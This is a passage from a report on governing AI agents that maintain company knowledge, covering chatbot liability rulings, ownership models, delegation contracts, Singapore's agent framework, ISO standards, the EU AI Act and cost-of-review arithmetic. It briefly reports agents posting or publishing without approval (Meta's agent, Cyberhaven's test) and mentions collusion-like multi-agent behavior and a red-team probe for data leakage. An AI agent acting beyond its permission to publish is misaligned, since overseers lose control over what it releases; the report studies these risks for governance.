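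Her evidence consists of case studies, so it shows how this happens but not how often. Companies can easily create a crumple zone while trying to close a responsibility gap. They worry that no one answers for an agent's articles, so they put a person's name on each one.

Clayton's statement about the engineer who acted comes close to using a colleague this way. The engineer had a choice and had reason to know that a bot had written the advice, but had no say in whether the bot could post. Penney's position with version 9 was similar. She knows refunds and might have questioned the draft, but her screen showed the faulty summary as the source.

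### What courts have decided

Outsiders rarely care which employee approved a statement. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022, after his grandmother died. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found every element of negligent misrepresentation, as listed by the Canadian law firm Lerners: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading,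 the airline made it negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The damages were C$650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*), and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a weak precedent because the tribunal that decided it can't bind other courts. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* expresses doubt that small claims courts will set the rules on AI and corporate liability. Barry Sookman's article *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

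The case does show which errors could be expensive for the retailer. If KB-214 told everyone they had 45 days, a shop customer who bought a $300 mixer because of that promise might have a claim like Moffatt's. Version 9 made the opposite error and understated the time some customers had. Their terms of sale already gave them 45 days, so they could rely on their contract, provided someone told them about it.

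A higher court reached a similar result in Germany in May 2026. The website of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot that described its two managing directors as specialist surgeons. They are doctors but have no such qualification, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which rejected every defense the company offered:

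- The chatbot acted autonomously. The court replied that the company had chosen to use it and could set limits on its answers. After the complaint, Aesthetify easily stopped the false claims with a new instruction and a keyword filter.
- A contractor built it. The company has to answer for its contractor.
- The company's own texts, which it said were the chatbot's only training material, contained no such claim. The court held that Aesthetify should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and should have tested for false answers before launch.
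- People know that chatbots make mistakes. The court found that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and suspected that Aesthetify would not have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them.

The court's answer on autonomy is also a practical reply to Matthias. No person chose the words, but a company chose the system and could correct it. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and to pay €260 in costs for the warning letter. It did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal.

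Later that month, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) explains that one overview contained the claim that a publisher ran subscription scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, partly because they contained claims that appeared in no source, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the facts themselves. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal. If other courts follow the same reasoning, a company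 whose agent merges several outside documents into a false statement may find it hard to blame the documents.

The Hangzhou Internet Court was more lenient in January 2026, when it dismissed a claim by a user named Liang over a university campus that an AI system had invented. The system had promised to pay him ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports the court's view that AI has no legal standing as a person. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the promise did not bind the operator and that Chinese courts ask whether the operator was at fault. However, Liang had asked a general-purpose system about a university its operator didn't run, whereas Air Canada and Aesthetify were answering questions about their own business. The case therefore does little to protect a retailer whose AI misstates its refund policy.

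DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and Hamm rulings as a possible trend towards strict liability (liability without fault). That overstates the Canadian ruling, *Moffatt*, which depended on a finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care. The firm knew of no similar American ruling by June 2026. However, California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

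### Four ways to assign ownership

None of these rulings settles who should answer inside the company. Organizations have four main options.

| Who answers | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each item | Knows the subject, and readers know whom to ask | May have no control over the agent, or own too many items |
| An owner for each agent | Can notice a pattern across articles and switch the agent off | May know nothing about refunds |
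| The organization as a whole | Can compensate customers and pay for better controls | Nobody in particular has to correct the article |
| The organization and its vendors | Gives the company that can repair the software a reason to do so | Contracts often limit what vendors pay, and the cause can be hard to prove |

These options work better together if the retailer divides the duties clearly. Penney answers for the content of KB-214. Keane answers for how the agent works, including its permissions and source list. The retailer answers to customers, regardless of what Penney or Keane did. Its contract with the vendor can require notice before the model changes, access to logs after an incident, and payment for specified failures, such as a gateway that didn't record what the agent read.

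Dividing the duties also creates gaps. Nobody owned the summary that caused the error in version 9, because the retailer regarded it as the agent's working material. Once other agents could rely on the summary, it needed an owner like any other knowledge item. Penney and Keane may also each assume that the other has checked something. Nobody appears to have compared these ownership models in working organizations, so the case for combining them rests on their having different weaknesses.

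### Holmström's delegation contracts

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an agent may do in one workflow. It is not a legal agreement, but it would settle many of these questions before the agent starts work. Casual use, such as brainstorming, doesn't need one. Holmström considers a contract necessary for recurring work in which the agent's output can become the organization's action, and insufficient by itself for high-stakes uses such as safety-critical control.

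The contract assigns the agent one of three tiers. At Tier 1, it drafts or recommends, and a person acts. At Tier 2, it can take narrowly defined actions if specified checks pass. At Tier 3, it completes a class of routine actions without prior approval, while people monitor it and can withdraw its authority. Moving up a tier requires a new decision, which helps prevent the agent from gradually going from drafting to publishing without anyone approving the change.

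Holmström's example is a billing agent. For the retailer's agent, the contract might look like this:

| Clause | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Workflow, system version, owner, tier | Support articles; baseline 42; Marta Keane; Tier 1 |
| I. Mandate | The task and the limits of acceptable performance | Draft changes to support articles from tickets and the terms of sale |
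| II. Authority | Permitted and prohibited actions; permissions | May read tickets and policies and submit drafts; may not publish |
| III. Control conditions | Evidence required, reasons to stop, records | Cite the exact clause; stop if tickets and terms disagree; log every source |
| IV. Assurance and risk | Performance thresholds; limits on possible damage | Suspend if over 2% of sampled drafts are wrong; no articles on product safety |
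| V. Revocation and renewal | Who can suspend the agent; what triggers a review | Keane or Penney; any change to the model, instructions or sources |
| VI. Approval | Signatures | Keane, the head of customer service and a technical reviewer |

The human owner and a responsible business owner sign every contract. A technical reviewer also signs if the agent uses tools or has write access. A reviewer from risk, legal, compliance or security signs at Tiers 2 and 3 and for any regulated or high-risk work. Keane is less likely to become a crumple zone because a more senior manager has agreed to the agent's tier in writing.

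Much of the reasoning depends on an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants, first reported in 2023. Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on tasks that suited it. On another task, chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it. The boundary between such tasks is the "jagged frontier" of Holmström's title. Because of it, Article I defines the task narrowly and a higher tier requires evidence from the workflow itself. For the reviews in Article V, Holmström draws on a study of machine learning in hiring, in which people discovered what they could automate only by working with the system.

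The evidence therefore supports the premise that success at one task is a poor predictor of success at the next. Nobody has tested whether delegation contracts reduce errors. The consultants were also individuals using a model that is now very old, not staff supervising an agent. Holmström acknowledges that the experiment identifies uneven ability and does not examine operational workflows.

The template's checklist of permissions also has a gap for knowledge work. It includes reading records, filling in fields and communicating externally, but not publishing to colleagues. Someone completing it for Meta's agent could have left "external communication" unticked without considering whether the agent should post on the forum. An organization should add internal publishing to the list and have a gateway enforce that permission, since a signed form can't stop an agent from posting.

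### An owner with 2,400 articles

Suppose the retailer's knowledge store grows and Penney becomes the named owner of 2,400 articles. Each needs a review every six months, which makes 4,800 reviews a year. The agent also proposes 400 changes a month, or another 4,800 a year. If she spends ten minutes on each review and each proposed change, the work takes 1,600 hours a year, roughly a full-time job.

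She also has a refunds department to run. If she can spare four hours a week for 46 weeks, she has 184 hours, or about 69 seconds per check. Irons and colleagues' participants needed almost that long to verify a single detail against a full article. Every article still has an owner on paper, but she has time to do little more than click "approve".

The number of articles that one person can properly own is roughly:

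Articles = minutes available per year ÷ (minutes per check × checks per article per year)

Penney has 11,040 minutes, and each article needs four ten-minute checks (two scheduled reviews and two proposed changes), so she can own 276 articles. The retailer would need nine owners like her. Reviewing the 2,000 least important articles only every two years would reduce the total checking time to 1,100 hours, still about six times what she has. Checking the agent's changes would take most of that time, so the retailer also has to limit how many drafts the agent submits or let it handle trivial ones under someone else's supervision. These figures are invented, but any organization can substitute its own.

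Penney needs authority as well as time. She must be able to withdraw an article at once, reject a source and stop the agent from editing anything she owns. When she discovered the faulty summary, she could change the source list herself. If she had needed to file a request with the software department, the agent might have repeated the mistake for weeks under her name. She should also be able to refuse articles she doesn't understand or has no time to check.

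She also needs the original source, alerts when it changes or when readers complain, and a list of the other articles and agents that rely on hers. At Meta, the engineer would have needed to know, before using the agent, that it could post without approval.

Penney's manager should judge her by whether she used her time and authority sensibly, since even a careful owner will miss some errors. An owner who expects punishment for every mistake has a reason to hide them. If an owner with 2,400 articles misses an error, the manager who assigned that many should be the first to explain. When Penney changes jobs, her articles need a new owner who has agreed to take them, because readers find a departed employee's name on a page as reassuring as a current employee's.

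## What do existing standards and laws require?

No standard or law appears to specifically cover AI agents that maintain an organization's knowledge. The retailer has to combine guidance on agents, standards for managing AI, a standard for managing knowledge and, if it does business in the EU, the AI Act. Most of these are voluntary. The retailer could follow all of them and still publish the false sentence that Ruth Penney approved in version 9 of KB-214.

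### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the guide that deals most directly with agents. IMDA launched it in January, published version 1.5 on May 20 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated that version on June 5. The framework is voluntary. It lists steps that organizations "should consider" and sets no penalty for ignoring them, although Singapore's ordinary laws, such as its data protection act, still apply to whatever an agent does.

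The advice has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront. The organization chooses suitable tasks and limits the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable. It divides duties among its teams and vendors, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
- Implement technical controls and processes. It tests the agent, introduces it gradually, monitors it and reviews later changes.
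- Enable end-user responsibility. It tells people what the agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong, and trains the staff who work with it.

IMDA judges a task's risk by how bad a failure would be (impact) and how probable it is (likelihood). The table applies IMDA's factors to the retailer's support-knowledge agent.

| Factor | Affects | The retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | A wrong refund period costs customers or the company money |
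| Access to sensitive data | Impact | It reads customers' complaints |
| Access to external systems | Both | It has none, but tickets contain text from strangers |
| Scope of actions | Impact | It can submit drafts but can't publish |
| Reversibility | Impact | Staff can restore an old version, but readers may have acted on the new one |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | It decides which tickets matter, then follows a template |
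| Task complexity | Likelihood | It has to reconcile tickets with the terms of sale |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | The vendor can change the model |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Other agents rely on what it writes |

This list is sensible, but it can make knowledge work look safer than it is. IMDA's example of a lower-impact use is an agent that summarizes internal meetings, as opposed to one that makes payments. Yet the retailer's trouble with version 9 began with a summary. IMDA does recommend considering how many business processes an agent supports, which would have raised the summary's rating if someone had counted the articles that depended on it.

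Publishing an article is also less reversible than it seems. The retailer can restore version 8 in seconds, but that doesn't undo what the chat agent already told 23 customers. IMDA lists "sending communications" as an example of an irreversible action, and the retailer should treat publishing the same way.

### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and anything a particular user wants to check. At the retailer, an agent might need approval to change a refund period, publish any article, read payroll files, or edit any article that Penney has marked as delicate.

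IMDA suggests that the system refuse an action by default if the approver is unavailable. This rule would have mattered in Cyberhaven's test, where agents often published before the user had replied. IMDA also prefers system-enforced limits over prompt instructions, especially for riskier actions.

The advice on what approvers should see is weaker. IMDA wants requests to be short and clear, stating the risk and perhaps a confidence score but leaving out long logs. But reviewers also need to see the source, as Irons and colleagues' experiment suggested. A request to Penney can be short if it includes the relevant clause of the terms of sale.

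IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's work and how long they take. If Penney approves 200 drafts in a row at 15 seconds each, her manager should worry. These figures don't measure how many errors she missed, so the retailer would still need to plant errors in some drafts to find out.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos decided which types of IT request to leave to an agent by scoring each on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

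| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | Resolve it with the user, without an engineer; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connection between systems | Diagnose it and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security change | Nothing |

If the retailer's 400 monthly changes were divided the same way, 240 would go out without approval. Penney would still have to check 120, which would take 20 hours at ten minutes each, and she has about 15 hours a month. The comparison also makes the retailer's situation look better than it is, because an employee whose password still doesn't work will complain immediately, but a customer who reads the wrong refund period may never find out.

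### When several agents work together

Version 1.5 added a discussion of risks in systems with several agents. An error can spread and grow; for example, an invented inventory figure can lead another agent to order far too much stock. Agents can also interpret the same request differently, pursue conflicting goals, or settle into behavior that looks like collusion. A company may create so many agents that nobody keeps track of them all, a problem called agent sprawl. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

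Its example of conflict fits the retailer well. A customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. If both could also write to the knowledge store, staff might find two official refund policies, each serving the goal of the agent that wrote it. Naming the terms of sale as the authoritative source would settle the conflict before either agent published.

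IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as separately, since some failures appear only in combination. It also recommends that agents exchange structured data instead of free text and have limited access to shared memory. Structured data would help preserve the conditions in KB-214. The limit on shared memory is harder to apply to a knowledge store, which exists to be shared. A reasonable compromise is to let every agent read approved articles but keep each agent's working notes private.

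### Knowledge work in Singapore's case studies

Four of IMDA's case studies concern agents that gather or write up knowledge. The companies supplied these accounts themselves and included no error rates, so the accounts show what is practical but not how well it works.

The case most relevant to knowledge integrity comes from Cyber Sierra, which built agents to answer security questionnaires at a large financial institution in Hong Kong. These questionnaires can contain hundreds of questions, and the system cut the time needed to answer them from typically more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. During development, the agent gave wrong answers when the document store contained several versions of a document, including expired ones. It also used answers from an earlier questionnaire as evidence, even though that questionnaire's own sources had expired.

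To fix the problem, Cyber Sierra mainly changed the store instead of the agent's instructions. It mapped how documents, policies and certificates were related and added details such as version and expiry date. Ordinary rules then selected only current, relevant documents. A second AI and automatic scores checked each answer against the retrieved evidence, and the system stopped if the agent failed three times. The document selection is close to the filtering by status that the retailer needs, but it would not have caught version 9, because the faulty summary was up to date.

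At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. They start only when a predefined workflow calls them, and they make no decisions about clients. People check the work after the agents assess the documents and again at the end. The earlier check can stop a misread figure from shaping the whole memo.

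PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports and divides responsibility among four groups. The owner of the use case is responsible for making sure the application is appropriate and properly supervised, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the system, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. The retailer divides duties between Penney and Marta Keane in a similar way. PwC keeps the report templates current, but the case study doesn't mention anyone assigned to correct a finished report that later proves wrong.

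City Developments, a property company, had the consultancy Knovel test whether its internal agent would reveal information to unauthorized staff. Knovel used seven accounts and covered four subject areas. A tester with access only to property data might try to learn a hotel's revenue by asking a series of indirect questions, and Knovel compared the replies with those an authorized user received. The same method could expose Daniel Osei's salary at the retailer if a tester thought to ask why support costs had risen.

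### Is Singapore's the only framework for agents?

Dedicated governance frameworks for agentic AI exist beyond Singapore's. IMDA's reading list includes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, another Singapore agency, and the Agentic Trust Framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It also includes a World Economic Forum report on evaluating and governing agents, which came out in 2025, before Singapore's framework. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) claimed in July 2026 that no such framework existed beyond Singapore's, which is wrong as written.

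Raji and Bashir were unlikely to find guidance from governments and industry bodies because it rarely goes through journal peer review. They searched academic databases for work from 2020 to 2025 and narrowed the results to 54 publications. They then dropped 33 papers and reports that had no formal peer review, leaving 21 articles.

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's launch announcement, describes the framework as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as comprehensive, though much of the other material on IMDA's list deals mainly with security.

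In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) observe that the main AI standards and laws set out objectives and controls but no unified way to govern a running agent as its autonomy grows. They propose a framework with four stages of autonomy. An agent moves up a stage when it has proved reliable, and logging and escalation rules stay in place as it does. They illustrate the framework with a customer service email agent but haven't evaluated it in a working company.

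### The knowledge management standard and its revision

ISO's *Knowledge management systems* (2018), usually called ISO 30401, is an international management system standard, meaning that it sets requirements for how an organization runs its knowledge management, such as having a policy, assigning roles, holding internal audits and correcting failures. An outside auditor can certify that an organization meets the standard, but adoption is voluntary.

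The standard is broader than document control. It requires an organization to acquire, apply and retain knowledge, and to deal with knowledge that is outdated or invalid. It also covers how knowledge passes between people and documents, using a scheme close to Nonaka's four conversions. An auditor could reasonably ask the retailer how it prevents staff from using version 7 of KB-214.

Under ISO's guiding principles, knowledge "is created by people", who form their own understanding of the input they receive. The committee that wrote the standard deals with human resource management, and it had good reason to assume this in 2018. Its warning that buying technology is not enough still holds. But the assumption is harder to apply when an agent writes the article. An auditor can ask whether the retailer's staff are competent and aware of the knowledge policy. It is less clear what competence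 means for the agent, or whose understanding its article expresses.

Critics have found other gaps. RealKM's *Evaluating ISO 30401 standard* objects to the requirement for a "knowledge management culture", because a new culture may be impossible without changes in people's roles and responsibilities. Penney, for example, would not have time to check her 2,400 articles, however enthusiastic she was about sharing knowledge.

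ISO is revising the standard and registered the second edition, *Knowledge management systems* (2026), as a draft international standard on April 24. The German standards institute's listing, DIN's *Knowledge management systems* (2026), gives September 17 as the end of public comment. Such a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and then a confirmation vote on a final draft (ISO, 2026). The 2018 edition remains current until ISO publishes its replacement.

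The draft's public descriptions don't mention AI. According to the scope in BSI's *Knowledge management systems*, the British consultation page, an organization can use the standard to develop and demonstrate its knowledge management capability and to produce value for "users, contributors, customers and other stakeholders". Scope statements rarely discuss technology, so the body of the draft may still contain requirements on AI. But the public descriptions give no reason to assume that the new edition will solve the problem of machine authors.

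### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's initiative

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary management standard for AI, and organizations can be certified against it. To conform, an organization must assess its AI risks, choose controls to address them, and justify leaving out any control on the standard's list. The listed controls cover event logs, data quality, records of where data came from, assessments of the system's effects on people, and plans for telling users about incidents.

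These controls could make a knowledge store much more reliable if the retailer interpreted "data" broadly. The terms of sale are clearly data that the agent uses. Summary S-12, which caused the error in version 9, was one agent's output and then became another agent's data. If the retailer had applied its data quality control to the summary, someone might have compared it with the terms before any agent relied on it. But the organization decides much of this under the standard. A certificate shows that an auditor found a functioning management system, but it doesn't show that individual articles are correct.

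NIST, the US standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. It also includes the concept paper on agent identity described earlier. The initiative gives the retailer some idea of where technical standards are heading, but its launch imposed no requirements. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary and applies to AI in general. Cheng and colleagues describe it as organizing the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk.

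### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system's risk category depends mainly on its use, not on whether it is an agent. The Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education, essential services and justice. Most agents that maintain help articles or company handbooks fall outside the list.

| Agent's task | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
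|---|---|---|
| Draft KB-214 from tickets and the terms of sale | No | Ordinary customer service is not on the list |
| Answer staff questions about travel expenses | No | It doesn't evaluate anyone |
| Rank job applicants from their files | Yes | The list includes recruitment |
| Record clerks' screens and score their performance | Yes | The list includes monitoring and evaluating workers |
| Help a judge research the law and apply it to a case | Yes | The list includes assistance to courts |
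| Help a law firm find old contracts | No | The entry on justice doesn't cover a firm's own files |

There are exceptions for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. Changing a system's purpose can also change its category. The retailer's agent found three late refunds that turned out to be staff errors. If a manager began using the agent to track which clerks made such errors and judge their performance, this writing assistant could become a high-risk system.

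For high-risk systems, three groups of duties matter most to knowledge work:

- Logging. The system must be able to record events automatically. The organization using it, which the Act calls the deployer, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.
- Human oversight. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.
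- Deployers' duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

The duty to give overseers authority and support is close to what Penney needs, but her agent isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require it for her. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is rather short for knowledge work. KB-214 has a review every six months, so an error that entered just after one review might not be found until the next, when the retailer could already be deleting the relevant logs.

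Under the Act's original text, the duties for these listed uses were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Guides written at different times give different dates, so a company should check its deadline in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Some transparency rules apply even to systems that aren't high-risk. People generally must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. An organization that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An article about refunds is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest, but a city's advice on flood defenses could. The exemption gives organizations a reason to name a responsible owner, but the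 rule doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

### When an agent's output becomes an official record

Laws on archives and freedom of information can also cover what an agent writes for a public body. The National Archives of Australia, for example, applies the same records rules to information that government agencies create with AI as to their other information. In 2025, the UK's technology department released a minister's ChatGPT conversations after a freedom of information request from *New Scientist*.

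If KB-214 were a tax office's article about refunds, staff couldn't simply delete version 9 after finding the error. They might have to keep the false text, Penney's approval and perhaps the chat agent's answers to individual taxpayers, each for a period that depends on the kind of record. These rules preserve evidence of what the office told people, whether or not it was true. An agency therefore has to keep an old version available to auditors while preventing agents from retrieving it as current advice.

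### How the rules compare

The table compares all these sources against six things a well-run knowledge store needs. The AI Act column covers only high-risk systems.

| Need | Singapore | ISO 30401 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST initiative | EU AI Act | Public records rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Mostly treated as a security matter | Left largely to the organization | Controls on data quality and origin | No requirement | Relevant input data | No |
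| Named ownership | For agents and their uses | Roles in the management system | Roles for AI systems | Research on agent identity | Competent people to oversee the system | The public body is responsible |
| Expiry | In a case study and advice on training | Must deal with outdated knowledge | No specific rule | No requirement | No | How long to keep a record, not how long it stays true |
| Correcting people already misinformed | A human contact for complaints | General corrective action | A plan for telling users about incidents | No requirement | Reports of serious incidents to the provider and authorities | No |
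| Audit trail | Logs that nobody can delete | Controlled documents and internal audits | Event logs | Research stage | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Keeps the output itself |
| Worker consent | Users' consent "where necessary" | No specific rule | Assessment of effects on people | No requirement | Notice to workers, not consent | No |

The AI frameworks are strongest on what an agent does, but controls on its actions can miss errors in what it writes. In version 9, the controls on the agent's identity, permissions and logs all worked, but the sentence it wrote was still false. IMDA's framework recommends training reviewers to notice when agents use outdated policies, and Cyber Sierra checks answers against evidence. However, the framework has no general requirement to compare each stored claim with an authoritative source.

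ISO 30401 has the opposite weakness. It treats invalid knowledge as a problem in its own right, but it assumes that a person created the knowledge and can explain it. The retailer could cover more by using both standards, assigning every article and summary an owner under ISO 30401 and tracing its data under ISO/IEC 42001, but it would have to work out for itself how to combine them.

The rows on correction and consent have the fewest entries. The retailer wrote to the 23 customers its chat agent had misinformed, but none of the AI frameworks would clearly have required it to. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has a stronger rule for personal data. An organization that corrects a person's data must normally tell everyone to whom it disclosed the old version, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If an agent wrongly recorded that Osei had failed a safety course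 and sent the record to three managers, the retailer would have to tell all three about the correction. The retailer could voluntarily follow the same rule when it corrects information about refund periods.

None of the frameworks in the table gives an expert a clear right to refuse when her employer wants to turn her know-how into an agent's instructions. IMDA's advice on consent covers the data of an agent's users, and the AI Act requires notice only for high-risk systems. The committee behind ISO 30401 is also drafting guidance on technology at work, ISO's *Human resource management* (2026), whose scope includes surveillance, automation and job elimination. Like ISO 30401, it would be voluntary. For now, the expert's protection comes mainly from privacy law, her employment contract and whatever her employer agrees to.

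## When is delegation worth its cost?

The standards and laws mostly let each organization decide how much checking is enough. The retailer could have Ruth Penney review every draft or none of them. Simple arithmetic shows where her time is worth spending.

### A rule for review

Let *p* be the probability that an item is wrong and *d* the probability that a review catches the error. Let *L* be the loss if the error spreads, *k* the cost of repairing an error caught in review, and *c* the cost of the review itself. The expected cost per item is then:

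Without review: *pL*

With review: *c* + *pdk* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that review pays when

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *k*) > *c*

Suppose 4% of the agent's drafts are wrong, Penney catches 60% of the errors, a repair costs $20, and a review costs $8 (ten minutes at $48 an hour). These numbers are invented. If an uncaught error would cost the retailer $500, catching it saves $480 after the repair. A review then saves 0.04 × 0.6 × $480 = $11.52 on average, which is more than it costs. If an uncaught error would cost $300, a review saves only $6.72 on average, and the retailer would do better to publish without one.

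The loss usually grows with the number of readers. If a wrong article costs the retailer $2 per reader, review pays from 177 readers:

0.04 × 0.6 × (2 × 177 − 20) = $8.02

That count should include people who read other items based on this one. Summary S-12 would have looked too obscure to review, but it caused the error in version 9 of KB-214, which reached well over 100 customers.

We can also use the rule to compare a careful review with a quick one. At the same wage, a 69-second check costs $0.92. If it catches 25% of errors, then at *L* = $500 it saves $4.80, or $3.88 net of its cost. The ten-minute review saves $3.52 net, so the quick check is slightly better. At *L* = $2,000, the careful review is much better, saving $39.52 net compared with $18.88 for the quick check.

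### When the averages mislead

The rule assumes that the retailer knows these rates, that errors are independent of one another, and that a review never makes a correct draft worse, any of which may be false.

The error rate is hard to estimate precisely. If the retailer checks 100 drafts and finds four errors, the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%. At *L* = $500, review is worth its cost only if the rate is above 2.8%, so a sample of 100 is too small to show whether the retailer should review. The catch rate is also unknown until someone plants errors to measure it.

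Errors also often share a source. One faulty summary might put the same mistake into 30 articles. If Penney finds it in the first article, she can search for the other 29, so that review is worth far more than the value calculated with the rule. If she misses it in the first, she will probably miss it in the rest. It therefore makes sense to review at least one article from each source before reviewing several from the same one.

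A more serious problem arises when the costliest errors are also the hardest to catch. Suppose half of the errors are typing mistakes, which cost $50 each and which Penney catches 90% of the time. The other half are misread definitions, which cost $950 each and which she catches 30% of the time. The averages are still $500 and 60%, but a review now saves

0.04 × (0.5 × 0.9 × $30 + 0.5 × 0.3 × $930) = $6.12

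That is less than the $8 it costs, although the estimate based on averages was $11.52. Beck and colleagues found a similar gap between the catch rates for mistyped numbers and broken definitions, so the retailer should estimate the rates separately for each kind of error.

### Agent or employee?

The same method can show whether to use the agent at all. Suppose an employee takes 45 minutes to write an item, at a cost of $36, and gets 1% of items wrong. The agent's draft costs $1, and Penney reviews it as before.

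By hand: 36 + 0.01*L*

By agent, with review: 1 + 8 + 0.48 + 0.016*L*

The $0.48 is the average cost of repairs, and 0.016 is the share of items that are wrong and get past Penney. The agent is cheaper until *L* reaches $4,420, or 2,210 readers at $2 each. Above that, its extra errors cost more than the labor it saves, and a person should write the item.

At *L* = $500, the agent saves $23.52 per item. If the gateway, logs and audits cost $60,000 a year, the retailer needs about 2,550 items a year to break even. Only items that someone would otherwise have written count towards that total. The agent proposes 4,800 changes a year, but many may be changes that nobody would have bothered to make.

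### Experts and the cost of checking

Firms had to ration expert time long before AI. In a 2000 paper, the economist Luis Garicano explained why they organize knowledge in hierarchies. Training everyone to solve every problem would be expensive, so most workers learn to handle the common ones and pass the rest up to a few specialists. The number of cases this arrangement can handle is:

Cases = questions the expert can answer ÷ share of cases passed up

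Penney has about 15 hours a month, enough to answer 90 ten-minute questions. Penney and the agent can handle 450 cases a month if the agent refers 20% of them to Penney, and 900 if it refers 10%.

Workers in Garicano's model know when they are stuck, but an agent may write a confident answer to a question it should have passed to Penney. Penney then has to check the agent's answers as well as answer hard questions, and the checking grows with the agent's output.

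Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. They use these two costs to divide work into four zones. The examples here come from the retailer.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial": stating a refund period, which one clause confirms | "Runaway risk": explaining from 50,000 chats why customers leave |
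| Hard to automate | "Human artisan": repairing a blender, which anyone can then switch on | "Pure tacit": winning back an angry customer's trust |

The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one because a company can gain by publishing unchecked work while customers or other firms bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink, because companies that automate junior work stop training future experts, and today's experts write down the knowledge that trains their replacements.

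The theory explains why chatbots and short pieces of code caught on early, since users could check the results in seconds. But it probably treats the cost of checking as more fixed than it is. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, showing people three relevant passages instead of a full article cut the time per correct judgment by more than a quarter. If better tools halved the cost of Penney's review to $4 without lowering her catch rate, review would be worth its cost once a document had 94 readers, instead of 177.

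### When output outran review at arXiv

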